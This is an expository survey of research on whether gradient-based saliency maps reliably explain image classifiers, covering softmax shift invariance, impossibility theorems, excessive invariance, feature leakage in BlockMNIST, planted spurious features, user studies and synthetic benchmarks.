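Suppose a picture has two pixels, u = 1 and v = 1, and a classifier has logits S₁ = 2u and S₂ = 0. The logits are (2, 0), the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the gradient of the first logit is (2, 0). Adding 100v to both logits changes them to (102, 100) but leaves the probabilities the same for this picture and every other. The gradient of the first logit is now (2, 100), so v appears fifty times as important as u, although v has no effect on any probability. Adding −2u to both logits instead would make the gradient of the first logit zero everywhere and leave its saliency map blank.

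Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding any function g(x) to all the logits adds ∇g to every logit gradient but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. They conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own". This goes further than the loan example because the original and modified classifiers agree on every input, not only on realistic ones. Keeping only the part of the gradient that points along the data would therefore not remove the ambiguity.

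Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations at the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to all thousand logits. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top left corner of the picture, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. The alteration needed no training, and a user who looked only at the network's answers could not detect it.

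Ordinary training would not remove such a shared term either. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. These derivatives add up to zero, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together. Any term the logits share is a by-product of the network's starting weights and of how it learned to tell the classes apart.

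Tests of contribution have the same problem if they use logits. In the example, setting v to zero lowers the first logit from 102 to 2 without changing the answer. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy when deleting pixels to test a saliency map.

The obvious fix is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability:

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k.

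Adding a function g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term. It also adds ∇g to the second term, because the probabilities sum to 1, so the two contributions cancel. For the altered classifier above, the weighted average of the two logit gradients is (1.76, 100). Subtracting it from (2, 100) leaves (0.24, 0), the same as for the original classifier.

For the correct class, this gradient is the negative of the loss gradient. Szegedy and colleagues used loss gradients in their search, so the softmax argument does not affect it. The argument does apply to the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues, which differentiate a single logit even though the network's answer depends only on how the classes' logits compare.

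When the network is confident, however, the loss gradient is so small that random effects of training can dominate it, as Srinivas and Fleuret warn. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids both problems. It is (2, 0) for both versions of the example, and it does not shrink when the network is confident. But with a thousand classes, someone has to choose which two to compare, and the pixels that distinguish an ostrich from a goose may not be those that distinguish it from a lorry.

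Srinivas and Fleuret also show that immunity to the softmax shift does not make a gradient reliable. Suppose someone adds a fine wave to the loss,

ε sin(m(x₁ + … + x_D)),

where D is the number of pixel values. The loss changes by at most ε, but each derivative can change by as much as mε, and the sum of their absolute values by mεD. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most a thousandth, while every derivative can change by 100.

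Those derivatives are correct, but only over tiny distances. The wave repeats whenever one pixel value rises by 0.00006, and the smallest step in a standard image file is 0.0039, so a single step passes through about 62 waves. The derivative at one point therefore can't be used to predict the effect of any visible change.

Two results suggest that waves of this kind do not dominate real networks. The fast gradient sign method often succeeds, even though it moves every pixel by a visible or nearly visible amount using only one gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could predict the success rate of small attacks from the size of the loss gradient. Neither result would make sense if the gradient reversed within a hundredth of a brightness step. But Smilkov and colleagues observed fluctuating derivatives, which show that parts of the gradient do change over short distances. Only measurements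 on trained networks, not the proof, can establish how much of an ordinary gradient comes from such waves.

### Logits as a model of the images

If training does not control what the logits have in common, it is puzzling that logit gradients often show a recognisable object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation that starts from a different reading of the logits. Define the joint probability density of an image x and a class i as

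p(x, i) = exp(S_i(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the ordinary softmax, so every classifier of this type contains an *implicit density model*, which assigns a density to images as well as probabilities to classes. If all classes are equally common, the logarithm of the density of images within class i is S_i(x) plus a constant. The constant disappears on differentiation, so

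∇log p(x | i) = ∇S_i(x).

On this reading, the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class under the implicit model. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies every class's density at x by exp(g(x)), which changes the image's overall density but not the relative probabilities of the classes. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look meaningful to the extent that this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images in each class.

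To test it, they made the resemblance better or worse and looked at what happened to the gradients. They used *score matching*, a method for fitting a density through its derivatives, which minimises the average over the training images of

trace(H) + ½‖∇S_i‖²,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the correct class's logit, and the trace is the sum of its diagonal entries. The second term is smallest when the logit is level at a training image, and the first favours a logit that curves downwards around it. Together they encourage a peak at each real image. Computing the trace directly is expensive, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it from the difference between the logit of an image and the logits of noisy copies. They also had to penalise extreme curvature, because the peaks would otherwise become infinitely sharp.

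They trained four networks of the same design on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. One had ordinary training, one added score matching, and one added "anti-score-matching", which pushes the trace up. The fourth added only a penalty on the size of the logit gradient. They then generated images from each network by starting with random inputs and following the gradient of a class's logit upwards, and tested whether a separately trained classifier could identify the intended class.

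| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the last two networks were smoother and less noisy. The same two networks had the clearest gradient maps, and the anti-score-matching network had the noisiest. Image quality and gradient clarity were therefore correlated, as the hypothesis predicts.

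The reason is less clear from the experiment. The network with the highest score was not trained as a density model. Srinivas and Fleuret infer that penalising the gradient implicitly leads to density modelling, but score matching also penalises the gradient, so smaller and smoother gradients could explain both successes. In their measurements, the ordinary network gave noisy versions of photographs a higher density than the photographs themselves, which counts against the idea that ordinary networks contain a good model of images. They do not explain why ordinary training should produce even a partial resemblance, though they mention that the usual training procedure may keep gradients small as a side effect.

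A further test compared the maps as explanations. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest with the image's average pixel value and measured how much accuracy remained. Surprisingly, on the ordinary network, the maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks picked out expendable pixels better than the ordinary network's own map did. The most likely reason is that the clearer maps locate the object, and any competent classifier loses accuracy when the object disappears. If so, a map can score well on this test by showing label information in the picture, even if it records the network's sensitivity poorly.

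Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. If someone must use them, they recommend networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. That second recommendation suits someone who can choose which network to train, but it does not help explain a network already in use.

### What a single gradient rules out

Each argument so far constructs a particular function with a misleading gradient. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more generally what someone who receives an explanation can conclude about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

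They begin with a class of functions F, which represents what the person already knows about the model. After seeing the output at an input x₀, the person can rule out every function in F with a different output there. The explanation then lets them rule out every remaining function whose explanation differs. The explanation is *informative* if, with positive probability over a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some set of outputs on that sample that was possible before. If every such set remains possible, however large the sample, the explanation is uninformative.

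A linear function's gradient and its output at one point together determine the whole function. But the gradient is uninformative if someone knows only that the function is differentiable and stays within some distance ε of a linear one, however small ε is.

Let f be the real model and g any other function in the class with the same output at x₀. A random sample almost never contains x₀, so there is a small ball around x₀ that contains no sample point. We can construct a function that equals f in the inner half of the ball and g outside the ball, with a smooth join between them. This function has the gradient of f at x₀ and the outputs of g on the whole sample, so knowing the gradient at x₀ does not rule out the behaviour of g on the sample.

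The same idea works for all differentiable functions, and for all polynomials. It also works if the gradient is continuous and never exceeds a known size, because a gradient of limited size can still change direction arbitrarily fast. A limit on how fast it changes is what makes the difference. If the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, then

f(x₀ + r) ≥ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·r − ½β‖r‖².

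Suppose that the gradient has length 3. With β = 2, any step along it shorter than 3 is certain to raise the output, but with β = 2,000 the guarantee covers only steps shorter than 0.003. The gradient counts as informative in both cases, because the definition requires only that some region of positive probability is affected. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a useful explanation.

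They prove similar results for other kinds of explanation. SHAP scores an input feature by the average effect of fixing it at its actual value, over all subsets of the other features. An *anchor* is a simple rule that the input satisfies, together with how often inputs that satisfy the rule get the same label. A *counterfactual* is an input with a different label.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
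|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both the gradient's size and its rate of change; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for some but not all inputs | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
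| Some counterfactual | Continuous functions; differentiable functions; decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Continuous functions; differentiable functions; decision trees of any depth |

The last two rows apply to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is a counterfactual, and the search by Szegedy and colleagues does not guarantee that the one it finds is the nearest. Finding an adversarial example establishes the network's answer at that point, but for an arbitrary continuous function, nothing follows about any other point. If the example is known to be the nearest, then every input closer to the picture must receive the original answer. Proving that an adversarial example is the nearest is therefore much more informative than finding one, but also much harder.

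Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients is still uninformative for the classes in the middle column, because the construction can be repeated around every point. But this result only concerns what can be concluded with certainty. If a thousand randomly chosen pictures all had small gradients, it would be reasonable to conclude that large gradients are rare among such pictures, even though the theorem permits no conclusion about the next sample. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic account to future work.

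The framework also assumes tabular data that spread over the whole input space, whereas there are many directions in which photographs hardly vary. A real network has a fixed number of weights, so it cannot be an arbitrary differentiable function. The negative theorem applies to a person who knows only that the network belongs to the class F. One remedy is to give that person, along with the gradient, a radius and a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. The gradient then becomes informative even if the person otherwise knows only a limit on its size, but someone has to prove the guarantee for the network in question.

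*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers a different group of methods, those that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

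The problem appears even in functions of one input. The functions f(x) = x/2 and h(x) = min(2x, 3 − x) both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x from 2 raises f and lowers h. Someone who sees a score of 1 and predicts "it will rise" with probability q is right with probability q for f and 1 − q for h. The average is ½ for every q, the same as for tossing a coin.

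The plain gradient is not complete, so this theorem does not cover it. It is ½ for f and −1 for h, which gives the right answer for a small enough change. For larger changes, it can fail in the way that Günther and colleagues describe, because it depends only on the function's behaviour immediately around the input. A complete method can fail to reflect even that local behaviour, because its scores must account for the whole distance from the baseline.

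Both are worst-case results. They prove that a class contains functions on which a method fails, but they don't estimate how often trained networks are among them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends stating the question precisely and then answering it more directly, by running the model repeatedly on suitably altered inputs. Two runs would answer the question above, one at x = 2 and one at a slightly higher value. An input with thousands of pixels can be altered in an enormous number of ways, so the approach depends on having a narrow question.

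### Flat gradients and excessive invariance

A small gradient is as easy to misread as a large one. In the extreme case of a decision tree, the output is constant between cuts, so the gradient is zero at almost every input. Günther and colleagues prove that this zero gradient is uninformative even for trees at most three cuts deep. It rules out a cut exactly at the input, but the next cut could be at any distance.

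ReLU networks can behave in a similar way. Suppose the correct logit leads by 5, and the only thing that can reduce the lead is a neuron that subtracts

ReLU(1000(t − 0.01)),

where t is the size of a change along some direction. At t = 0 the neuron is inactive and the gradient of the lead is zero. It becomes active at t = 0.01, and by t = 0.015 the lead has gone. The gradient at the original picture contains no trace of this neuron, so an attack that relied on that gradient alone would fail, although an adversarial example lies very close by.

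If there were a limit on how fast the gradient changes, a zero gradient would guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size could change the answer. When the gradient of the lead is zero and changes by at most β per unit of distance, a perturbation of length t can reduce the lead by at most ½βt². For a lead of 5, no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the answer if β = 10, but that distance shrinks to 0.01 if β = 100,000. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump at the border between two linear pieces, so no finite β holds across the whole input space, and a guarantee needs another basis, such as a Lipschitz constant.

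Even a truly stable network may fail to respond to changes that should alter its output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied changes that turn a picture into a picture of something else while the network's output stays the same. They call the results *invariance-based adversarial examples*. In an ordinary adversarial example, by contrast, the network responds to a change that should not matter.

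To produce them, Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, uses the first few as the logits and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks at the time. They joined the logits from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. They could combine almost any image content with any set of probabilities for the thousand classes this way.

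Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure on an artificial task with a known rule. The inputs were points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. It reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction. When they trained a second classifier on the numbers that the first did not use, it did not have this weakness in the region they examined, so those numbers still contained information about the radius.

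The effect also occurs in networks that can't be run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues used a gradient-based search to alter images until ResNet152, a standard ImageNet classifier, gave them approximately the same logits as quite different images. They explain why this procedure resembles an ordinary adversarial attack. Suppose that a slightly altered picture of a dog has the logits of a picture of an ostrich. This mistake can be described as too much sensitivity, because the network's answer changed while the object stayed the same, or as too much invariance, because the network gives the same answer for a dog and an ostrich. The description depends on whether one starts from the original dog picture or the ostrich picture.

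Gradients alone cannot reveal this kind of invariance. Along any path that keeps all the logits constant, every logit gradient is perpendicular to the path, so each step has zero first-order effect on the logits. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logit gradients at each picture, which span at most 1,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of an AlexNet-sized input, so at least 149,528 independent directions have no first-order effect on any logit. Most of this invariance is probably harmless, and a classifier needs some of it to ignore irrelevant detail. It becomes a fault only where moving along such directions turns one object into another, and someone has to judge what the pictures show to recognise that. A dark region in a saliency map could therefore contain what identifies the object.

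Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss. Let z_s be the logits and z_n the numbers that the network ignores. The total information about the label y in an image x splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s),

where the last term is what the ignored numbers add once the logits are known. Training increases only the first part. When several features each predict the label well, a network that has found one of them gains little from using the others, much like the function in the earlier example that copies one of two equal inputs and ignores the other. On ordinary data this costs nothing, but it matters as soon as someone alters the feature that the network uses and leaves the rest alone.

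Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to prevent this. This forces information about the label into the logits. They prove that if none of it remains in the ignored numbers, the logits keep as much information about the label under altered data as the original images contained, provided the alterations meet two conditions. The alterations must not make the ignored numbers more informative about the label, and knowing the ignored numbers must not make the logits more informative about it. The second condition excludes cases like the two coins, where neither coin is informative until the other is known.

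## Experiments in which the informative pixels are known

The proofs show that a gradient can mislead, but not how often this happens in trained networks. This is hard to measure with ordinary photographs because nobody knows which pixels a network used. Researchers have therefore built images in which a region they chose determines the label. They train a network on these images, check that its answers depend on that region, and test whether the gradient is large there and small elsewhere.

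These experiments need to check that the network uses the planted region, because a network can ignore an informative feature, and a gradient that avoided the region would then be correct. The usual check is to remove a region and see whether the prediction changes, which tests whether the region contributes to the prediction. The experiments therefore mostly test whether sensitivity reliably indicates contribution in images where the contributing region also contains the label information.

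### A digit and a pattern

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. The digit block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The pattern block contains a square patch of straight and slanted lines in both classes.

The researchers trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, ResNet18, and both labelled 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the pattern block to zero left the predictions unchanged for almost every image, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet the logit gradients were large on both the digit block and the pattern block. The results were the same for the digits 2 and 4, for 3 and 7, and for all ten digits as ten classes.

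In a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always in the upper block. Ordinary networks trained on these images had large gradients on the digit and small ones on the pattern. Only the placement of the blocks had changed, so the gradient on the pattern in the first dataset must be related to the digits that appear in that place in other images. Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient for one image highlights both the informative feature in that image and the places where informative features occur in other images.

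Networks trained with the digit on top were only about 55% accurate when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned to rely on its position, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

The control also gives evidence about how much the random initial weights affect the gradients after training. In BlockMNIST-Top, the lower block hardly varies, if at all, so nearly every direction within it is off-data. The theorem by Melamed and colleagues suggests that sensitivity from the initial weights would remain there, but the gradients were small. Weight decay, which Shah and colleagues used by default, is a likely reason. They also compared gradients before and after training on four ordinary image collections. The trained gradients were at least ten times larger than the initial ones and uncorrelated with them, so they seem to come mostly from training.

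### Why training spreads the gradient

A version with ten numbers instead of an image makes leakage easy to follow. In each input, one of the first five numbers is 1 or −1 and the other nine are 0. The label is the sign of the number that isn't zero. The last five numbers never carry any information. The simplest function that gets every label right is

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅.

When x₃ = −1 and the other nine numbers are 0, the output is −1, which is correct. The gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five, and it would be the same if the signal were in x₁ or x₅. So the gradient separates numbers that are sometimes informative from numbers that never are, but it does not identify which one is informative in this input. Contribution does, because replacing x₃ with 0 changes the output from −1 to 0, while replacing any of the others with 0 changes nothing.

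The gradient is still a correct measure of sensitivity, because the function would respond to a signal in x₁ if there were one.

A different function gives the same labels without any leakage:

g(x) = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − ½) − ReLU(−xᵢ − ½)], for i from 1 to 5.

Each term is unaffected by its number until the number exceeds ½ in absolute value, so at x₃ = −1 the gradient is 1 for x₃ and 0 for everything else. A network with one hidden layer can represent either function, but f can use one pair of neurons for all five positions, while g needs a separate pair for each. With weights of the same total size, f separates the two classes about nine times more widely than g. Training tends to find solutions that separate the classes widely, which is also why it produced the fragile solution for the clusters that Frei and colleagues studied.

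Shah and colleagues prove a more general result for inputs made of d blocks of numbers, under these assumptions:

- The labels +1 and −1 are equally likely.
- One block, drawn at random from the first half, contains a fixed pattern of length 1 multiplied by the label.
- Every block also contains random noise of length at most η, where η is below 1/(10d).
- The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons in the limit of infinite width, and training adjusts both layers.

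Chizat and Bach showed earlier that if gradient descent converges in this setting, it converges to a *max-margin classifier*. Such a classifier makes the correct answer's smallest lead across all the data as large as possible for weights of a fixed total size. The theorem is that for some max-margin classifier, the loss gradient on every input has the same non-zero length on every block in the first half and is zero on every block in the second half. The proof constructs this classifier explicitly. With ten numbers and no noise, its output on the data is about 0.2 times the sum f.

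The theorem establishes only that such a classifier exists. There could be other max-margin ones with different gradients, and the proof doesn't establish which one training would reach. So Shah and colleagues also trained networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on the ten-number data. The ordinary network got every label right, and its gradient gave equal weight to all five numbers, as in the theorem. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in each number had a gradient only on the signal. That network could not have used the plain sum, which fails once every number can change by more than 0.2.

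### Do other attribution methods avoid leakage?

Multiplying the gradient by the input solves the ten-number problem. For the input with x₃ = −1, the product is −1 for x₃ and 0 for all the others. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same answer. But this works only because the uninformative numbers are exactly zero, whereas the pattern block in BlockMNIST contains bright lines. Suppose two of its pixels have the value 1 and derivatives of 1 and −1. Blanking the whole block doesn't change the output, because the effects cancel, but gradient times input still gives the two pixels scores of 1 and −1.

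In an appendix, Shah and colleagues tested five other methods on BlockMNIST, though not gradient times input. The five were Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (which discards negative values during the backward pass) and occlusion (which covers small patches of the image and records how the output changes). With ordinary networks, all five highlighted the pattern as well as the digit, and layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet sometimes highlighted only the pattern. When the digit was always on top, the methods highlighted only the digit, except for layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet, which still highlighted the pattern too.

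Occlusion is the most surprising failure because it uses no derivatives and measures contribution directly. The researchers had already found that blanking the whole pattern block almost never changes the answer. The two findings are compatible because small patches can have effects that the whole block doesn't. In the example, covering one of the two pixels changes the output by 1, but covering both changes nothing. A logit can also change without changing which class has the largest logit.

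### A test on ordinary pictures

To find out whether the problem extends beyond constructed images, Shah and colleagues devised a score called DiffROAR. It adapts an earlier procedure, remove and retrain, in which researchers delete pixels and train a new network on what is left. The steps are:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their derivatives.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
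3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

If accuracy is 60% with the top 10% of pixels and 45% with the bottom 10%, the score is 0.15. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest derivatives predict the label better than those with the largest.

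Ordinary ResNets had negative scores on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, whenever k was below about 40%. These scores were at most around ten percentage points below zero. Three other convolutional designs trained on CIFAR-10 scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points at k = 20%, so ordinary networks' scores are better described as close to zero than as always negative. Using loss gradients instead of logit gradients gave similar results.

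Fully connected networks followed a different pattern. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, their scores were positive at every level below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the scores were no better than random for most values of k.

Leakage does not obviously explain this difference. The digit to be read is roughly centred in SVHN pictures, so its position varies little and leakage should be weak, which fits the positive scores. But the clothes in Fashion MNIST are centred too, and the gradients did badly there, so something other than variation in the object's position must also affect the scores.

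Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four collections, and larger perturbations during training raised the scores further. On SVHN at k = 10%, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than ordinary networks.

DiffROAR measures how much label information a new network can extract from the selected pixels, but the original network may have relied on something else. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and point to evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features. They also note that if every pixel on its own reveals the label, all rankings score zero, so the score can't distinguish between them. For these reasons, they put more trust in BlockMNIST, where they know which pixels are informative.

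### Objects pasted into scenes

Two years earlier, Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used more natural images and reached a more favorable conclusion about plain gradients. They pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, so that each of ten objects appeared in each of ten scenes. They then trained one network to classify the objects in these images and another to classify the scenes.

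Removing regions confirmed that the two networks used different parts of the picture. Without the pasted objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scene with grey lowered the scene network's accuracy to 9.8%. Yang and Kim then tested several attribution methods in three ways.

One test compares the scores that a dog's pixels get in the two networks. The scores should be much higher in the network that names objects than in the one that names scenes. Plain gradients showed only a weak contrast, and Grad-CAM did best among the methods that score image regions.

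Another test uses only the scene network. A pasted dog should get a lower score than the scenery it covers, because the scenery is more useful for naming the scene. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test more often than the other methods.

In the remaining test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture left a network's logits almost unchanged. Jacobsen and colleagues had similarly searched for images with matching logits. A good attribution method should give the region about the same score with and without the dog. Most methods scored the region much higher with the dog in over 80% of the images, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM did not. Methods that multiply by the input are at a disadvantage because the dog's pixel values enter the map directly.

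These results do not contradict BlockMNIST, because these tests are less strict. A pasted object passes the second test if it scores slightly below the scenery behind it, whereas Shah and colleagues tested whether the gradient is small throughout the uninformative region. The weak contrast between the two networks is also roughly what leakage would produce, because objects are placed at random and any spot that holds a dog in one picture holds useful scenery in others.

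### Planted faults

People often inspect a network to find out whether it relies on something it shouldn't. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately created this fault by training a network on images in which all the birds appeared against a sky and all the dogs against a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so it had learned the backgrounds.

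The network's gradients were indeed large on the background. The researchers measured this with structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated noise. The gradient maps scored 0.62 against a mask with all its weight on the background. This number calls for some caution, because two maps can have a high score without ranking the pixels similarly. In the same paper, a network trained on clothes and one trained on handwritten digits produced gradient maps for pictures of clothes with a similarity of 0.70, although their rankings of the pixels were uncorrelated.

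The maps also did not help detect wrong labels in the training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, then compared the maps that two networks gave for a training image, one trained with the correct label for that image and the other with the wrong label. The similarity between the maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control that the bird experiment lacked. They planted a small text tag in the training images of one class, such as a hospital's initials on X-rays of children's hands. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to that class. As the control, they used networks in which this happened less than 10% of the time. They then gave tagged images to both kinds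 of network and compared the gradient maps with a mask covering only the tag.

| Images | Similarity to the mask, network that relies on the tag | Similarity to the mask, network that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Gradients highlight the tag almost as much in networks that don't use it as in networks that do, and for dog photographs they highlight it slightly more in the networks that don't. The first column of numbers alone is therefore not enough to show that gradients detect the fault. Adding the tag and checking how the predictions change distinguishes the two kinds of network far more clearly, but it requires knowing what to add. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed a third kind of planted signal, a blurred background, which a person would also find hard to see in the map.

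Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found the same kind of false alarm in methods other than the plain gradient. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of images, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks trained on the first set did use the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class. But five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted the watermark for all the networks, even those trained without it. Whether the test image had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the attribution scores, and the training set for at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't depend on the network.

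### What people make of the maps

Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use such maps to find faults. In the 2020 study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps for the second network did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong.

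That study had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps helped. The 2022 study, with 200 participants, included such a group but tested SmoothGrad instead of plain gradients. The median rating for a network that relied on a planted signal was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without any explanation, whether or not participants had been warned about such signals. The maps seem to have made participants slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. They rejected it only when they had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

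### Recent benchmarks

In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) scored plain gradients, with random maps for comparison, on two of the standard image sets in which the informative pixels are known, XAI-TRIS and CLEVR-XAI. Each XAI-TRIS image is 8 by 8 pixels and contains a four-pixel shape that determines the class. The set has four versions, which differ in how the shape affects the picture. CLEVR-XAI contains realistic computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the task was to decide whether most of the objects were metal or rubber. The table gives the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel lay on the shape or, for CLEVR-XAI, on one of the objects.

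| Task | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape added to the background at a fixed place | 67% | 70% | 9% |
| Shape multiplies the background's brightness | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| Shape moves and turns from image to image | 77% | 97% | 5% |
| Label depends on a combination, as with the two coins | 21% | 20% | 5% |
| Metal or rubber (CLEVR-XAI) | 28% | 29% | 16% |

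The gradient did better than chance on every task, so it contains information about where the shape is, but the amount depends heavily on the task. The gradient is much less informative when the shape multiplies the background, because the derivative at each of the shape's pixels then depends on the random brightness behind it.

The plain gradient had its best result on the moving shape, which a simple account of leakage doesn't explain, because leakage should be worst when the position varies from image to image. This may be partly because checking only the highest pixel is a lenient test. Only 35% of the gradient's total magnitude lay on the shape, though an even spread would have put just 6% there. The versions also differ in more than position, so this is not a controlled comparison like the one between BlockMNIST and BlockMNIST-Top.

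On the realistic scenes, 16.2% of the gradient's magnitude lay on the objects, compared with 15.4% for a random map. This small difference may be due to the benchmark as much as to the gradient. Katakam assumed that the network, which was 91.5% accurate, had to use all the objects of the dominant material, but did not test this by removing them. A network could do well by using only a few shiny surfaces.

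Other benchmarks avoid such assumptions by measuring what the network uses. In FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, researchers remove a beak or a wing and treat the resulting change in the output as that part's true importance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extends this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reports significant limitations in the nine methods tested. But these benchmarks always treat a contribution to the output as the right answer, so they would count the gradient as wrong for four of the numbers in the ten-number example.

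### How far artificial images can be trusted

Networks may behave differently on photographs than on stacked digits or pasted dogs. Yang and Kim reply that their images are a simpler test, and that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. That is reasonable if the artificial images are easier in every way that matters. BlockMNIST is easier in most ways, since it has clean digits, only two possible positions and no clutter. But its digit appears in one of two places that do not overlap, and never in both at once. This could favour a solution that adds up the evidence from both places, like the sum f. In photographs, objects can appear almost anywhere and often overlap with the positions of objects in other pictures, so leakage could be weaker or take another form.

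Shah and colleagues chose the design to imitate real photographs, in which objects appear in different places and share simple elements, such as edges, with their backgrounds. Their results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 are consistent with the idea that ordinary gradients are poor guides to informative pixels, but they do not establish leakage as the cause, because nobody knows which pixels are informative in those pictures.

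The strength of the objection also depends on the claim it is used against. A single trained network with 99.99% accuracy and large gradients on a block it doesn't need refutes the claim that a large derivative always marks a pixel the prediction depends on, but not the claim that gradients are usually a fair guide in photographs. Testing the second claim requires photographs, and removing part of a photograph means replacing it with something else, which can create a picture unlike any the network has seen.

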